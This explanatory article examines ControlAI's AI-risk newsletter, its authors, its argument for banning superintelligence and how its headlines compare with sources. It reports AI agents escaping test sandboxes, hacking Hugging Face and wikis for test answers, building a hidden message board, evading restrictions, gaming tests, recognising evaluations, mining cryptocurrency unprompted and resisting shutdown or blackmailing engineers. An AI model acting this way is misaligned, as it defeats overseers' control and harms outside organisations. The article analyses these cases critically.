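# ControlAI's weekly newsletter on AI risk

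## Who publishes the newsletter and how an issue is put together

ControlAI campaigns for governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all mental tasks. The group's concern is that AI could cause human extinction. It publishes a free newsletter about once a week on Substack, which emails each issue to subscribers and keeps it on the web. Staff members Tolga Bilge and Andrea Miotti sign most issues. A typical issue in 2026 starts with an event at an AI company from a few days earlier, explains it to readers who do not follow the field, and asks them to contact their lawmakers.

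### The organisation behind it

Miotti founded ControlAI in 2023 and still runs it. According to its *About Us* page, the group is a private company limited by guarantee in the UK (a form without shareholders) and a 501(c)(4) in the US, a type of nonprofit that can have lobbying as its main activity. *Superintelligent AI*, ControlAI's home page in August 2026, lists the group's work under three headings: telling the public about superintelligence, helping people write to their representatives, and briefing policymakers. The home page links to the newsletter under the first heading, and the issues link to the letter-writing tool.

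Superintelligence was not always ControlAI's main focus. In February 2024 the group won support from 64 UK legislators for a ban on deepfakes, AI-made fakes of real people's faces or voices. From March it led an international coalition for the same cause, and it described the members as mostly from outside the AI risk field. The notes to *A narrow path to a good future with AI, with Andrea Miotti*, an October 2024 episode of the London Futurists podcast, list what the group then proposed on its website to control: deepfakes, scaling (building ever larger models), foundation models and AI itself.

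A critic on the forum LessWrong called ControlAI's leadership "quite consistently deceptive" and accused it of "strategic conflation" over existential risk. Miotti replied that the leaders had talked about that risk for years and had been close to the first to do so systematically in the mainstream media, and he pointed to a 2023 opinion piece in TIME. Whether or not the complaint was fair about earlier years, it hardly fits the current home page, where the first line ranks the extinction risk from AI with nuclear war.

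Several of the newsletter's writers came from Conjecture, a company that tried to make AI safe through research. Connor Leahy co-founded Conjecture in March 2022 and led it until 2026. He advised ControlAI, which seeks laws to stop the most powerful kind of AI, before joining it as US director in March 2026, when Conjecture was winding down. Alex Amadori and Max Winga, who also write for the newsletter, both did research at Conjecture.

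It is much less clear who funds ControlAI. The *About Us* page names staff but no donors, and US law does not require a 501(c)(4) to publish its donors' names. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, estimates that about $50 million a year would give ControlAI "a concrete chance" of securing an international prohibition within a few years. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) That documented figure is a request, and it gives little indication of how much money the group has. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum that favours giving the group more money, puts its UK lobbying team at roughly three full-time advisers. The newsletter is free to read, so the same unnamed donors presumably cover its cost.

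### What the basic terms mean

ControlAI's definitions of superintelligence vary. Its older home page described systems "more intelligent than all of humanity combined", while the August 2026 page describes AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". Alfour, a co-author of the budget proposal, describes AI that can fully replace and outmatch humans at any task, including hacking, social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information) and military operations. All of these are far beyond a chatbot, but their thresholds differ. A system could outdo the best human at every task and still be weaker than a large country, or than all of humanity working together. The difference seldom matters for a weekly newsletter, but it would matter a good deal to anyone drafting the prohibition, since a law that used the highest threshold would permit everything just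 below it.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions on computers, rather than only answering questions. Most of the incidents in the 2026 issues involve agents.

Loss of control here means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Specialists disagree on where it begins. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies AI risks, describes a review of existing definitions on its *All Governances Papers* page. Some writers count failures that already happen in today's systems, while others reserve the term for highly advanced AI, or for cases with no clear path back to control. Apollo proposes a scale with three grades: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. On this scale, ControlAI's March 2026 headline "We're Already Losing Control of AI Agents" can only be true in a sense near the mild end, whereas the extinction that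 the group fears would require strict loss of control.

The newsletter usually calls agents that act outside what their operators authorised "rogue AI". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects that the phrase is an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits clickbait headlines but hinders understanding by hiding other issues. The two sides disagree about how to present the facts, but they are closer on the facts themselves than the title suggests. The article counts three major incidents in which agents got out of their "sandboxes", the sealed software environments meant to contain them.

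Bilge and Miotti still use the word "rogue", which appeared in four of the five latest headlines in early November 2026. One of these, "Rogue AI Agents Attack Indian Organizations", uses it broadly. The article's opening lines attribute the attacks partly to cybercriminals who used AI deliberately, and an agent that follows a criminal's instructions has not gone rogue in the sense above.

### Writers, dates and addresses

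Reletter, a directory of email newsletters, lists seven author accounts for this one. One belongs to ControlAI as an organisation. The others are:

- Tolga Bilge, AI policy researcher
- Andrea Miotti, founder and chief executive
- Alex Amadori, policy researcher
- Connor Leahy, US executive director
- Max Winga, who handles public communications and works with online video creators
- "Gabe", with no job title, presumably Gabriel Alfour

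Bilge and Miotti share the byline on the August 20, 2026 issue and on the two March 2026 posts that were at the top of the newsletter's front page that month. How they divide the writing is not public. Substack's metadata for the August issue lists only Bilge as the author, which may mean that Bilge drafts and Miotti revises, or only that the software keeps the first name listed. Miotti, who co-signs most issues, also runs the campaign that they ask readers to join. The newsletter is the campaign's own publication and has no independent editor.

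The first issue is hard to date, but ControlAI was publishing on Substack by October 2, 2024, the date of *A Narrow Path*, a policy plan and the oldest post with a firm date. The newsletter may have started in 2023. In early November 2026, Reletter listed it as founded "3 years ago" and counted 167 issues, which at one a week would reach back to August 2023. However, Reletter may have dated the Substack account rather than the first email. If the newsletter began with *A Narrow Path*, 167 issues would mean about three every two weeks, which is possible because ControlAI also sends polls and plans between its weekly pieces.

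The newsletter's address has also changed. The London Futurists notes from that month already link to controlai.news, and Longterm Wiki's *ControlAI News* entry has a copy of the front page at that address from March 20, 2026. By August 20, new issues were appearing at blog.controlai.org. The newsletter moved between those two dates, around the time the group's main site was also moving from controlai.com to controlai.org. Older articles and social media posts still give the old address, so it is safer to search for an issue by its title.

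### One issue from top to bottom

*Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), the August 20 issue, shows how the parts of an issue fit together. The subheading, rather than the headline, gives the news that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had reportedly broken up the team that judges how dangerous its models are, shortly after conceding that one of them might have "critical" cyber capabilities. The team was called Preparedness, and the headline plays on that name to turn news about one team at one company into a claim about everyone.

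The text opens with "Last week, we reported" and a link to the previous issue, which had covered OpenAI's admission. It then introduces the new item, a Financial Times report on the team, followed by a line from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling models with hazardous abilities. Under that line, OpenAI should halt development if it builds an AI with critical cyber capabilities. "Critical" is the framework's most dangerous rating. These two short paragraphs give the reader the impression that OpenAI may be about to cross its own limit and has just broken up the team that watches it.

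Bilge and Miotti place the call to action at this point, between two ruled lines. In this issue, it is one sentence asking anyone concerned about the threat to contact their lawmakers with ControlAI's tools, followed by a subscribe button. They have not yet explained the threat, but someone who skims only the top of the email will still see the request. The link includes a tag with the issue's title, which is how campaigns usually count how many people reach a page from each email.

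Under the heading "Prepared?" the authors return to the news item more carefully. They report that OpenAI directly denied dismantling the team, but that the Financial Times, citing several people familiar with the move, said senior researchers had gone to different parts of other teams. Readers who stopped at the call to action would have seen the word "reportedly" but not the denial. The authors then cite as a precedent the Superalignment team, which OpenAI announced in July 2023 to work out how to control AI smarter than humans. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the company's computing power over four years, then disbanded it in less than a year.

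ControlAI then makes the issue's central claim: "Preparedness team or not", OpenAI is not ready for the risks that its framework tracks, or for superintelligence. This claim doesn't depend on whether the Financial Times was right. The news item introduces the subject, and the case for the headline has to rest on other evidence.

Most of that evidence comes from OpenAI itself. In a blog post two days earlier, the company had written that its coming Astra model might have a critical level of cyber capability. It had also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for success, for two weeks on its latest models while it improved security. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. To explain the pause, Bilge and Miotti retell a story from earlier issues, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked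 into Hugging Face, another AI company, to get the answers to a test. The agents worked together as a "swarm" and built a secret message board inside OpenAI, which the company did not notice for months. Bilge and Miotti grant that the damage at Hugging Face was limited, but they see no reason why a similar incident could not do much more harm.

The explanation for newcomers begins with the question of why training should be paused if the danger lies only in deployment. Bilge and Miotti first dispute the idea that a company can simply test a model and withhold it if it turns out badly. Testing an agent means running it, they point out, and the testers eventually have to give it a computer to act on, so an agent able to escape can do harm during the test. They add that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them, and that a test can reveal an ability or a goal but cannot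 show that one is absent. Engineers cannot find out by reading the program either, because a modern AI consists of hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers that a learning algorithm has set from data, and "we understand almost nothing" about what the numbers mean.

They give the direct answer only after this explanation. According to a talk by OpenAI's Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton at the Black Hat security conference, many of the agents in the swarm were in training at the time. The news item thus also gives readers a short lesson in how AI companies build and test models, with no equations and hardly any jargon.

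The piece uses bold type throughout, and someone who read only the bold words would get the conclusions but almost none of the evidence. The bold phrases include "Nobody is.", which ends the paragraph on preparedness, and "cannot control their AIs", which is part of a longer sentence about the leading AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic.

For the week's facts, the newsletter mostly links to outside sources, such as the Financial Times, The Verge, OpenAI's posts and the recording of the talk. For broader claims, it tends to link to its own earlier issues, as it does for the statements that Anthropic cannot control its AIs and that AIs can tell when someone is testing them. These links let a new reader catch up on the story, but checking the broader claims takes an extra step.

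### From roundup to single theme

ControlAI has long advertised the newsletter on its sign-up forms as "a weekly roundup of the latest AI news", and a 2025 issue titled "I'm sorry Sam, I'm afraid I can't do that" fits that description. On the social network Bluesky, ControlAI listed the issue's four stories: AIs that sabotage their own shutdown mechanisms, AIs that blackmail engineers, worrying abilities related to biological threats, and a researcher at Anthropic who wanted each version of the company's Claude model to build the next. The August 2026 issue is instead devoted to one question about one company. ControlAI has not dropped the roundup format entirely, since it opens an autumn 2026 issue about a "rogue fleet" of Chinese agents by promising a further item on the top AI companies.

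The headlines have changed more noticeably. The 2025 title is a joking reference to the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a ship's computer refuses an order in nearly those words; "Sam" is presumably Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. By the autumn of 2026, the headlines read like breaking news, as in "Wikipedia Hit by Rogue AI Attack" and "Breaking: OpenAI's Rogue AIs Hit Over 100 Organizations". This may be partly because the attacks of 2026 had victims outside the laboratory, whereas researchers had mostly provoked the blackmail and sabotage of 2025 in experiments, which made it easier to joke about them.

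*A Narrow Path*, the 2024 post, is a policy plan with no news in it. The Substack version carries only ControlAI's name. Miotti, davekasten and Tolga (2024) signed the plan's announcement on the Alignment Forum five days later, so Tolga Bilge and Miotti were already writing together before the present byline. ControlAI still had the plan on its front page in March 2026, next to that week's issue.

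The newsletter covers polls in separate posts. "New Poll: People Don't Want Superintelligence" went out on March 12, 2026 under the usual two names, with the quotation "Artificial intelligence should serve humanity, not the reverse" as its subheading. Campaign news also appears on discussion forums, where Miotti has posted pieces such as "First Bill Introduced to Ban Superintelligent AI" and ControlAI (2026) published a report on its results from December 2024 to January 2026. The newsletter's front page also links to a podcast, which ControlAI (2025) started with Winga as host. It has had three episodes. The first featured Miotti and Leahy, and in the second Winga talked for an hour and a half with Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who expects AI companies to lose control of AI.

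## How the newsletter argues from the week's news to extinction risk

Each week, Bilge and Miotti make much the same argument from a different news item. The first four steps below come from the August 20, 2026 issue, and the last two from "The Greatest Threat", the issue of October 9, 2025.

1. AI companies are trying to build superintelligence. Bilge and Miotti call it "an explicit goal of OpenAI and other AI companies".
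2. Modern AI is "more grown than coded", so its makers can neither specify what it will do nor find out by looking inside.
3. Tests can show that an AI has a certain ability or goal, but not that it lacks one.
4. Today's agents already escape their makers' control. OpenAI and Anthropic "cannot control their AIs".
5. Nobody could control a superintelligence either, and it might kill everyone. Bilge and Miotti (2025), in *Sam Altman’s latest warning that superintelligence could cause human extinction*, write that there is "no way to ensure" that it would not.
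6. Governments should therefore prohibit its development.

The newsletter can easily document the companies' aim by quoting Altman, who has written that OpenAI is "before anything else" a superintelligence research company.

The claim that tests can't rule out every failure is correct, but it also applies to aircraft and medicines, which regulators approve once the failure rate looks low enough. AI is harder to approve this way because models that recognise a test may behave differently in it, which makes tests a poor sample of ordinary use. And if the failure is extinction, nobody can learn from it and try again.

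A machine that nobody understands could still be harmless, so the newsletter then cites incidents as evidence that AI is dangerous.

### What the incidents add

In March 2026, the newsletter ran the headline "We're Already Losing Control of AI Agents" above the line "The iceberg looms closer", according to Longterm Wiki's copy of the front page. The headline describes the present, and the line below it warns of a disaster still to come. The word "already" connects them by presenting today's failures as the start of that disaster. The iceberg image assumes the step that most needs an argument, because a ship heading for an iceberg is on a known course, while people dispute whether misbehaving agents will lead to everyone's death.

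That month, Harvey's *This Week in AI* (2026) described an agent at Meta that posted an unauthorised analysis of company and user data on an internal forum and set off a security alert. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) reported that ROME, an agent from a team backed by Alibaba, tried to mine cryptocurrency during its training without being told to, setting off alarms before the researchers stopped it. Krueger's *Rogue AI is already here* (2026) listed three such cases and concluded: "One incident is a curiosity. Three in three weeks is a pattern." Whether three incidents are a pattern depends on how many agents were running, since three would be a lot among a hundred agents but very few among millions.

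A fuller record is METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR, which evaluates AI models, began the catalogue for a report covering February and March 2026. In 25 cases the agent knowingly went beyond its job and tried to hide something, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent in the catalogue effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from the logs. People still had a good deal of control, because they could check the records and find out what had happened.

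The July attack on Hugging Face, which runs a large online library of AI models, was more serious. Some of the OpenAI agents behind it were taking a test of their hacking skills at the time. Fortune (2026) reported that one agent had been outside its test area for a week before OpenAI realised, and that the FBI already had a report of the incident by then. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post on the anniversary of the book of that name, dates the first breakouts inside OpenAI to May and the big waves of online activity to June. Anthropic also had incidents that summer. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* includes the case of a model that tried to get money it had no permission to touch and put malicious code in a public store of software. The damage from both companies' incidents seems to have been limited.

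Bilge and Miotti treat the attack mainly as evidence that a leading company could not contain its own agents. Their warning that a similar incident could do much more harm is fair when applied to another hack, but it has very little bearing on extinction.

Other observers drew narrower lessons. Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, argued in its *Agents Find a Way* (2026) that the rogue-agent story misses the point, because OpenAI had made the model unusually persistent, removed its cyber safeguards and asked it to break into something. He found it unsurprising that the model used the weaknesses it found. Oliver Buckley, a professor of cyber security, thought the lesson was about containment. "The key takeaway is not that Skynet has arrived," he said in a comment that appears in SmartBrief's *Escape from AI*, referring to the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

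Shipper's explanation does not cover the secret message board, which nobody had asked the agents to build. If he is right about the attack, OpenAI was careless, and a more careful company could avoid the next one. That is not very reassuring, because the companies that failed to watch these agents would also have to watch a superintelligence. Katie Moussouris, a security expert, told Fortune (2026) in August that she was surprised at how loosely Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had been monitoring their models.

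Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, gives the account that best supports ControlAI's argument. He told Scientific American that the test was "totally normal" but the models had become powerful enough for a failed test to spill into real systems. If he is right, the same lapse will do more harm as models improve. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, expects more escapes for a similar reason, since it thinks computer security will take years to catch up. The public may also know about only some of the cases. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, quotes an OpenAI employee who said related incidents had been happening internally "for a while", and notes that a company can keep quiet about incidents that harm no outsider.

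All this is strong evidence that AI companies cannot reliably contain the agents they have now, but it leaves open whether people could contain something much smarter if they had long enough to prepare. ControlAI addresses this on its home page by saying that superintelligence could arrive before 2030 and that "no method exists" to contain or control it. Because the claim about methods only covers the present, the argument depends heavily on the early date. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2060 could accept the newsletter's account of every incident and still think there is time to find a method.

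Miotti's *We are closer to AI extinction than we think* makes the same case without citing any misbehaviour. It starts from the announcement of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit security flaws in every major operating system. The newsletter needs both Mythos, as evidence of what an AI could do if it got loose, and the incidents of misbehaviour, as evidence that AIs do get loose.

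### Altman as a witness

"The Greatest Threat" starts from an interview with Sam Altman. Mathias Döpfner, who heads the publisher Axel Springer, released it on October 1, 2025, as the first full conversation of a new podcast, *MD MEETS* (Döpfner, 2025). According to Bilge and Miotti, Altman repeated his 2015 comment that superhuman machine intelligence is the greatest threat to the existence of mankind.

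Bilge and Miotti treat this as an admission. They write that Altman's company is building the technology and that he has consistently played down the danger since mid-2023, probably to avoid adding to the pressure for regulation. People tend to believe a witness who speaks against his own interest. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues instead that such warnings serve the companies by drawing politicians away from duller harms such as statistical bias. The two accounts may both be right if Altman's motives changed. AlgorithmWatch is mainly describing 2023, when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a warning about extinction, and Bilge and Miotti say Altman changed his tone in the middle of that year.

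A bigger weakness is that Altman first made the admission in early 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, so it cannot rest on anything he saw there. His original wording, which Platformer quotes as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", was also milder than the newsletter's version, which lacks "probably".

Bilge and Miotti do report a good deal of what else Altman said. He described three ways in which AI could go "super wrong":

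- People misuse an obedient AI, for example to create a weapon.
- An AI pursues a goal, realises that humans could stop it and resists being shut down.
- Billions of people come to follow ChatGPT's advice on important decisions, and the combined effect is a catastrophe even though each answer was what its makers intended.

Bilge and Miotti reply to the misuse case that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence obedient, so the case becomes one about control. They call the resisting AI the classic "alignment failure", meaning a failure to give an AI the goals its makers want. They find the case of universal advice interesting but do not build on it, though it may be the one that troubled Altman most. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), recorded about two weeks after the Döpfner episode came out, he was more worried about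 AI that persuades people by accident than about a deliberate takeover.

ControlAI has also attributed to Altman an extinction risk of 2%. That number appears neither in "The Greatest Threat", where he says only that people should "absolutely" take the risk seriously, nor in the MD MEETS episode description, so it rests on ControlAI's account. Checking the recording could show whether Altman offered the number himself or accepted one that Döpfner put to him. When the gossip outlet TMZ asked Altman for the odds in 2026, he gave no number and said "very low", according to The BL:UF's *AᵢPOCALYPSE NOW?* (2026).

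In the October issue, Bilge and Miotti cite not only Altman but also Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to support the view that superintelligence could cause extinction. Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes that most people would survive. The estimates that alarmed the public in September 2026 have the same problem. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) puts them at 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher, but they are for "AI catastrophe" rather than extinction.

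Bilge and Miotti quote nobody in "The Greatest Threat" who thinks the risk is small, and they mention no such person in their explanation of testing and training in the August issue. Sceptics were easy to find. The Royal Gazette's *AI superintelligence the greatest threat to humanity, says Sam Altman* (2025), a newspaper article on the same warning, ends with Brent Smolinski of IBM, who called the talk of superintelligence "totally exaggerated". Smolinski questioned how near the technology is, not whether anyone could control it, so quoting him would not have weakened the newsletter's argument much. But readers who see only the warnings will think that experts agree more than they do.

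### The step from misbehaviour to extinction

An AI agent that cheats on a test is very different from one that kills eight billion people. To cause human extinction, an AI would need a reason to come into conflict with humans and the power to win, and something would have to make the conflict end with everyone dead.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that an AI will want to preserve itself only if someone designs it to. He says humans want to survive and dominate because evolution made them that way, and an AI has no such history.

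The best reply is that an AI can seek to survive without a survival instinct. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that is still running and has money, computing power and access, so a capable agent may seek those things as means. Safety researchers call these convergent instrumental goals. ROME is a small example, since it mined cryptocurrency when that was not part of its task. The Hugging Face attack is a larger one, since the agents sought internet access to get test answers. Yudkowsky and his co-authors add that OpenAI's agents looked into their own mortality and sometimes sacrificed themselves. One would expect self-sacrifice from agents for which survival is only a means, whereas it is hard to reconcile with a survival instinct.

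This reply deals with LeCun's point about evolution, but it doesn't show how strong such tendencies will be. An agent may grab resources for one task and still accept being switched off afterwards. Developers can also train against the behaviour, though they could not be sure the training had worked if Bilge and Miotti are right about testing.

Even a real conflict need not end in extermination. An AI that wanted to be left alone could disable its off switch and take over key systems but let people live. It might do so because it found them useful or valued them slightly, and a very powerful system could keep humanity alive with a tiny share of its resources. Humans have driven many species to extinction, but they have also spent money to save others that were of no use to them.

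In the October issue, Bilge and Miotti write that extinction requires no ill will. An AI might cover the Earth in solar panels or heat the atmosphere for its own purposes, and people would be like ants on a building site. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because construction kills the ants on the site, but ants as a whole survive. The solar panels are the better example, since they would cover the whole planet. Even then, the AI would have to care nothing at all for human survival. The newsletter's evidence is that nobody can specify what an AI cares about, which shows that total indifference is possible but not how likely it is.

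The October issue gives some evidence of AI's power from biology. Researchers used an AI called Evo to design new viruses that attack bacteria, and 16 of them worked. Bilge and Miotti conclude that AI could clearly design viruses that kill people. The experiment makes this more plausible but doesn't demonstrate it, because the viruses infect only bacteria. A deadly epidemic would also be much smaller in scale than human extinction.

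### Why prohibition

The newsletter's evidence supports the claim that AI could cause extinction much better than the claim that it will. This may be enough to justify its policy, because few people would accept even a small chance of extinction in return for better software. The case for the policy doesn't strictly depend on extinction either, since most people would also want governments to prevent an AI from permanently taking control, even if it let everyone live.

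In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport regards the companies' goal of superintelligence as a fantasy but still wants governments to intervene, because he does not trust people who say they would risk a catastrophe to reach it. He wants AI research to continue, but objects to how a few companies are doing it.

In the Döpfner interview, Altman proposed global governance, with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. Bilge and Miotti welcome the idea and say that ControlAI had already proposed such an agency in *A Narrow Path*, its 2024 plan. ControlAI accepts what Altman says about the danger but wants a much stricter remedy. The IAEA inspects nuclear power stations so that countries can keep running them, while ControlAI does not want anyone to run a superintelligence, even under inspection.

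*A Narrow Path*, published in 2024, has three phases. Countries would first adopt laws and institutions to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They would then set up an international system strong enough to survive rivalry between states, and only after that work towards powerful AI that stays under human control. ControlAI's home page in August 2026 has a shorter and stricter demand, that countries prevent the creation of superintelligence "by anyone, anywhere", with no end date. The newsletter's argument fits the 2024 plan better, because its claims about inspection and testing are about what scientists cannot do yet. Those claims are a reason to wait until scientists can, but a permanent ban would also need the claim that they never will.

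## How its reports compare with their sources

The newsletter's argument relies heavily on the week's incidents, so the accuracy of ControlAI's reporting matters. In the two October 2026 issues below, the headlines overstate what the sources say, but the opening sentences are much closer to them. The worst error in the August 20 issue is in the text, where Bilge and Miotti omit a condition that changes the story.

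### The Preparedness team

The headline "Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI" is an opinion, so no document can prove it right or wrong. The text below it makes two claims that are easier to check. One is that OpenAI dismantled its Preparedness team. Bilge and Miotti attribute this claim to the Financial Times, then report OpenAI's denial.

The Financial Times's sources described senior researchers moving to other teams, which is milder than "dismantled". OpenAI's objection to the word is reasonable if those researchers kept assessing dangerous capabilities after the move, but the newspaper's use of it is fair if they went on to other work. Bilge and Miotti don't look into this or say who at OpenAI now judges whether a model is too dangerous.

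The other claim is that under OpenAI's own framework, the company "should halt development" if it builds an AI with critical cyber capabilities. The issue links to the framework's second version, from April 2025. In it, OpenAI commits to halting further development only until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI itself writes.

Leaving out the condition makes anything short of a full stop look like a broken promise. The training pauses reported in the same issue look at least partly like what the framework asks for once the condition is included, whether or not they were enough.

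About two weeks after the issue came out, OpenAI announced its most powerful model so far and rated its cyber capabilities Critical, according to midian182's *Researchers uncovered AI agents that hijacked a German wiki*. A reader who knew the rule only from the newsletter would think OpenAI had plainly broken it. Under the actual rule, that depends first on whether OpenAI had written its standard and whether the new safeguards met it.

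The omission does little to help ControlAI. A company that decides for itself when a pause can end protects the public less than one that stops outright, and Bilge and Miotti could have made that point against OpenAI. They probably left the condition out to keep the second paragraph of an email short. They were more careful with OpenAI's statements about the model, keeping the hedges "can no longer rule out" and "may have".

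### The Wikimedia findings

On October 5, 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, published the results of an investigation into AI agents on its sites. ControlAI's headline was "Wikipedia Hit by Rogue AI Attack".

The foundation believes that OpenAI operated the agents. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) and Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, describe what it found:

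- **Edits.** Agents edited Wikimedia's wikis without the approval that the volunteer editors require for bots. None of the edits went to pages that general readers see, and almost all were tests. Some were "potentially malicious" attempts to use a citation tool as a proxy, meaning a way to fetch data from other sites through Wikimedia's servers.
- **A note-taking tool.** Agents tried to use Etherpad, which Wikimedia hosts for its community, as a proxy too, and failed. Others used it to take notes on their tasks, but this did not seem to develop into coordination.
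- **Traffic.** Agents sent so many automated requests that they "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May.

The foundation found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

A reader who saw only ControlAI's headline would probably imagine vandalised articles or stolen passwords. "Attack" is a defensible word for the attempts to turn Wikimedia's tools into proxies, but "hit" is harder to defend because the Etherpad attempts failed and the edits were not visible to readers. The most visible harm was an outage of a service for querying Wikidata, the database of facts behind Wikipedia, but the foundation was not sure that the agents had caused it.

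The outage was real. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) reports that half of outside queries timed out and that six servers returned data more than 20 hours old. The agents had sent the query service hundreds of thousands of questions and crawled millions of pages. Wikimedia relies on donations, so its donors pay for the extra traffic and the staff time spent tracing it. Wikimedia can document this harm better than it can document an attack, though the harm is less dramatic.

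Other outlets wrote more careful headlines about the same statement. Muncaster (2026), in *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*, also uses "rogue", but attributes the claim to Wikimedia, and "abused" covers both the failed attempts and the traffic. In Greig's headline, the agents try to edit pages and compromise the tool. Greig is less precise in the article, where he describes the edits as unpublished. The foundation said only that they were not on pages with "visibility to general readers".

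ControlAI opens the issue with a "seemingly endless number of rogue AI attacks" and claims that in many cases "we're not learning about them from the AI companies". The evidence supports this second claim well. Wikimedia did its own investigation. Outside researchers discovered only months later that OpenAI agents had taken over DseWiki, a small German programming wiki, for about six weeks. According to a news report carried by Euronext, OpenAI did not say why it had kept the activity secret. In September, *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) described further undisclosed attacks that researchers had found on Australian government sites, a US data site and the University of New Mexico.

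The late disclosures are also a better reason for new laws than the Wikimedia incident itself. Whatever their views on superintelligence, lawmakers could require companies to report such activity promptly.

### The hundred notifications

The previous issue covered a case that did come from an AI company. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that by September 26 it had notified more than 100 organisations of what it called "misaligned agent activity". The Reuters report, as it appears in Geo News' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* (2026), describes it as "unauthorised activity". ControlAI's headline was "Breaking: OpenAI's Rogue AIs Hit Over 100 Organizations".

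The first sentence of the issue is better because it keeps the essential fact that the figure counts notifications. ControlAI writes there that OpenAI has notified over 100 organisations "about attacks on them or otherwise harmful activity by its AIs". ControlAI added the word "harmful", though an agent can do something unauthorised without hurting anybody. But ControlAI then quotes OpenAI's explanation that it notifies organisations when its AIs "bypass their security" controls, so some of the cases were serious by OpenAI's account.

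The activity varied. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI могли атаковать более 100 организаций* (Кашеварова, 2026), a Russian summary of a Washington Post report, lists attempts to make websites carry out commands they were not built for, to use sites as message boards, and to get round some security checks. The organisations could therefore include both a club that found strange messages on its old wiki and a government department whose security an agent bypassed. ControlAI's headline describes them all as "hit", although OpenAI was still working out which cases were only attempts and which were real intrusions, according to *Больше 100 организаций под прицелом. OpenAI раскрыла новый масштаб самовольной активности ИИ* (Антипов, 2026).

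The figure could also be too low, because OpenAI still had roughly 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data to review, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026). "Over 100" may therefore overstate the number of break-ins but understate the number of organisations the agents affected in some way.

Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that the agents were in training or testing when they affected the organizations, which included four Australian government bodies. A newcomer might suppose from the headline that ChatGPT had started attacking people. The timing does not make the activity harmless, but it means that OpenAI could have stopped it before offering the models to any customer.

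ControlAI could easily have written an accurate headline. The Reuters report appears in Deccan Chronicle as *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026), which is only slightly longer than ControlAI's headline and has the same number, the same company and the word "rogue". The main difference is that OpenAI "alerts" the groups, which is what happened.

### The word "rogue"

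Like Techdirt, the journalist Eoin Higgins objects that the word "rogue" treats software as a person. He adds that the word excuses the companies by blaming the machine.

Philip Torr, an AI safety expert at the University of Oxford, told Scientific American that the model behind the Hugging Face attack "wasn't malicious; it was just doing what it was optimized to do". He compared AIs to the genie in *Aladdin*, whose master has to specify each wish exactly. This comparison still treats AI as a kind of person, a habit Techdirt dislikes, but a genie does exactly what its master asks, while a human rogue knowingly breaks the rules. People who think of AI as a genie will want engineers to specify goals better, and those who think of it as a rogue will want tighter containment and more monitoring.

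The evidence partly fits both accounts. The agents on DseWiki shared test answers, as one would expect from software that pursues a score too literally. They also shared tactics for evading their restrictions, which is closer to what people mean by rogue behaviour, even if they did it only to get better scores.

People also use the word "rogue" for very different things. Furze (2026), in *Rogue AI*, reviews the summer's incidents and concludes that none of them involved a rogue AI, and that this is why they should worry people. His examples include a gym-goer in Australia who lost a place on a waiting list to somebody else's AI assistant, and a government that lost 2,500 personnel records to a swarm of open-source agents. The assistant was presumably doing its job. If so, anyone who watches only for disobedient AI will miss the harm that AI does to other people while following its user's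 instructions.

ControlAI's headline about Indian organisations has this problem, since criminals were running some of the agents. The others had strayed out of AI companies' safety tests, according to Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (2026), which covers the warning from CERT-In, India's cyberattack response agency. Both kinds got in through old, well-known security gaps, so installing updates would help protect an Indian company against either.

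ControlAI mostly uses the word "rogue" to blame AI companies, not to excuse them. The phrase "OpenAI's Rogue AIs" identifies OpenAI as the owner, and in the August issue Bilge and Miotti criticize OpenAI and Anthropic for being unable to control their own products. The complaint that the word excuses the companies does have some force in general, since a bank that calls one of its traders "rogue" is usually asking people not to blame the bank.

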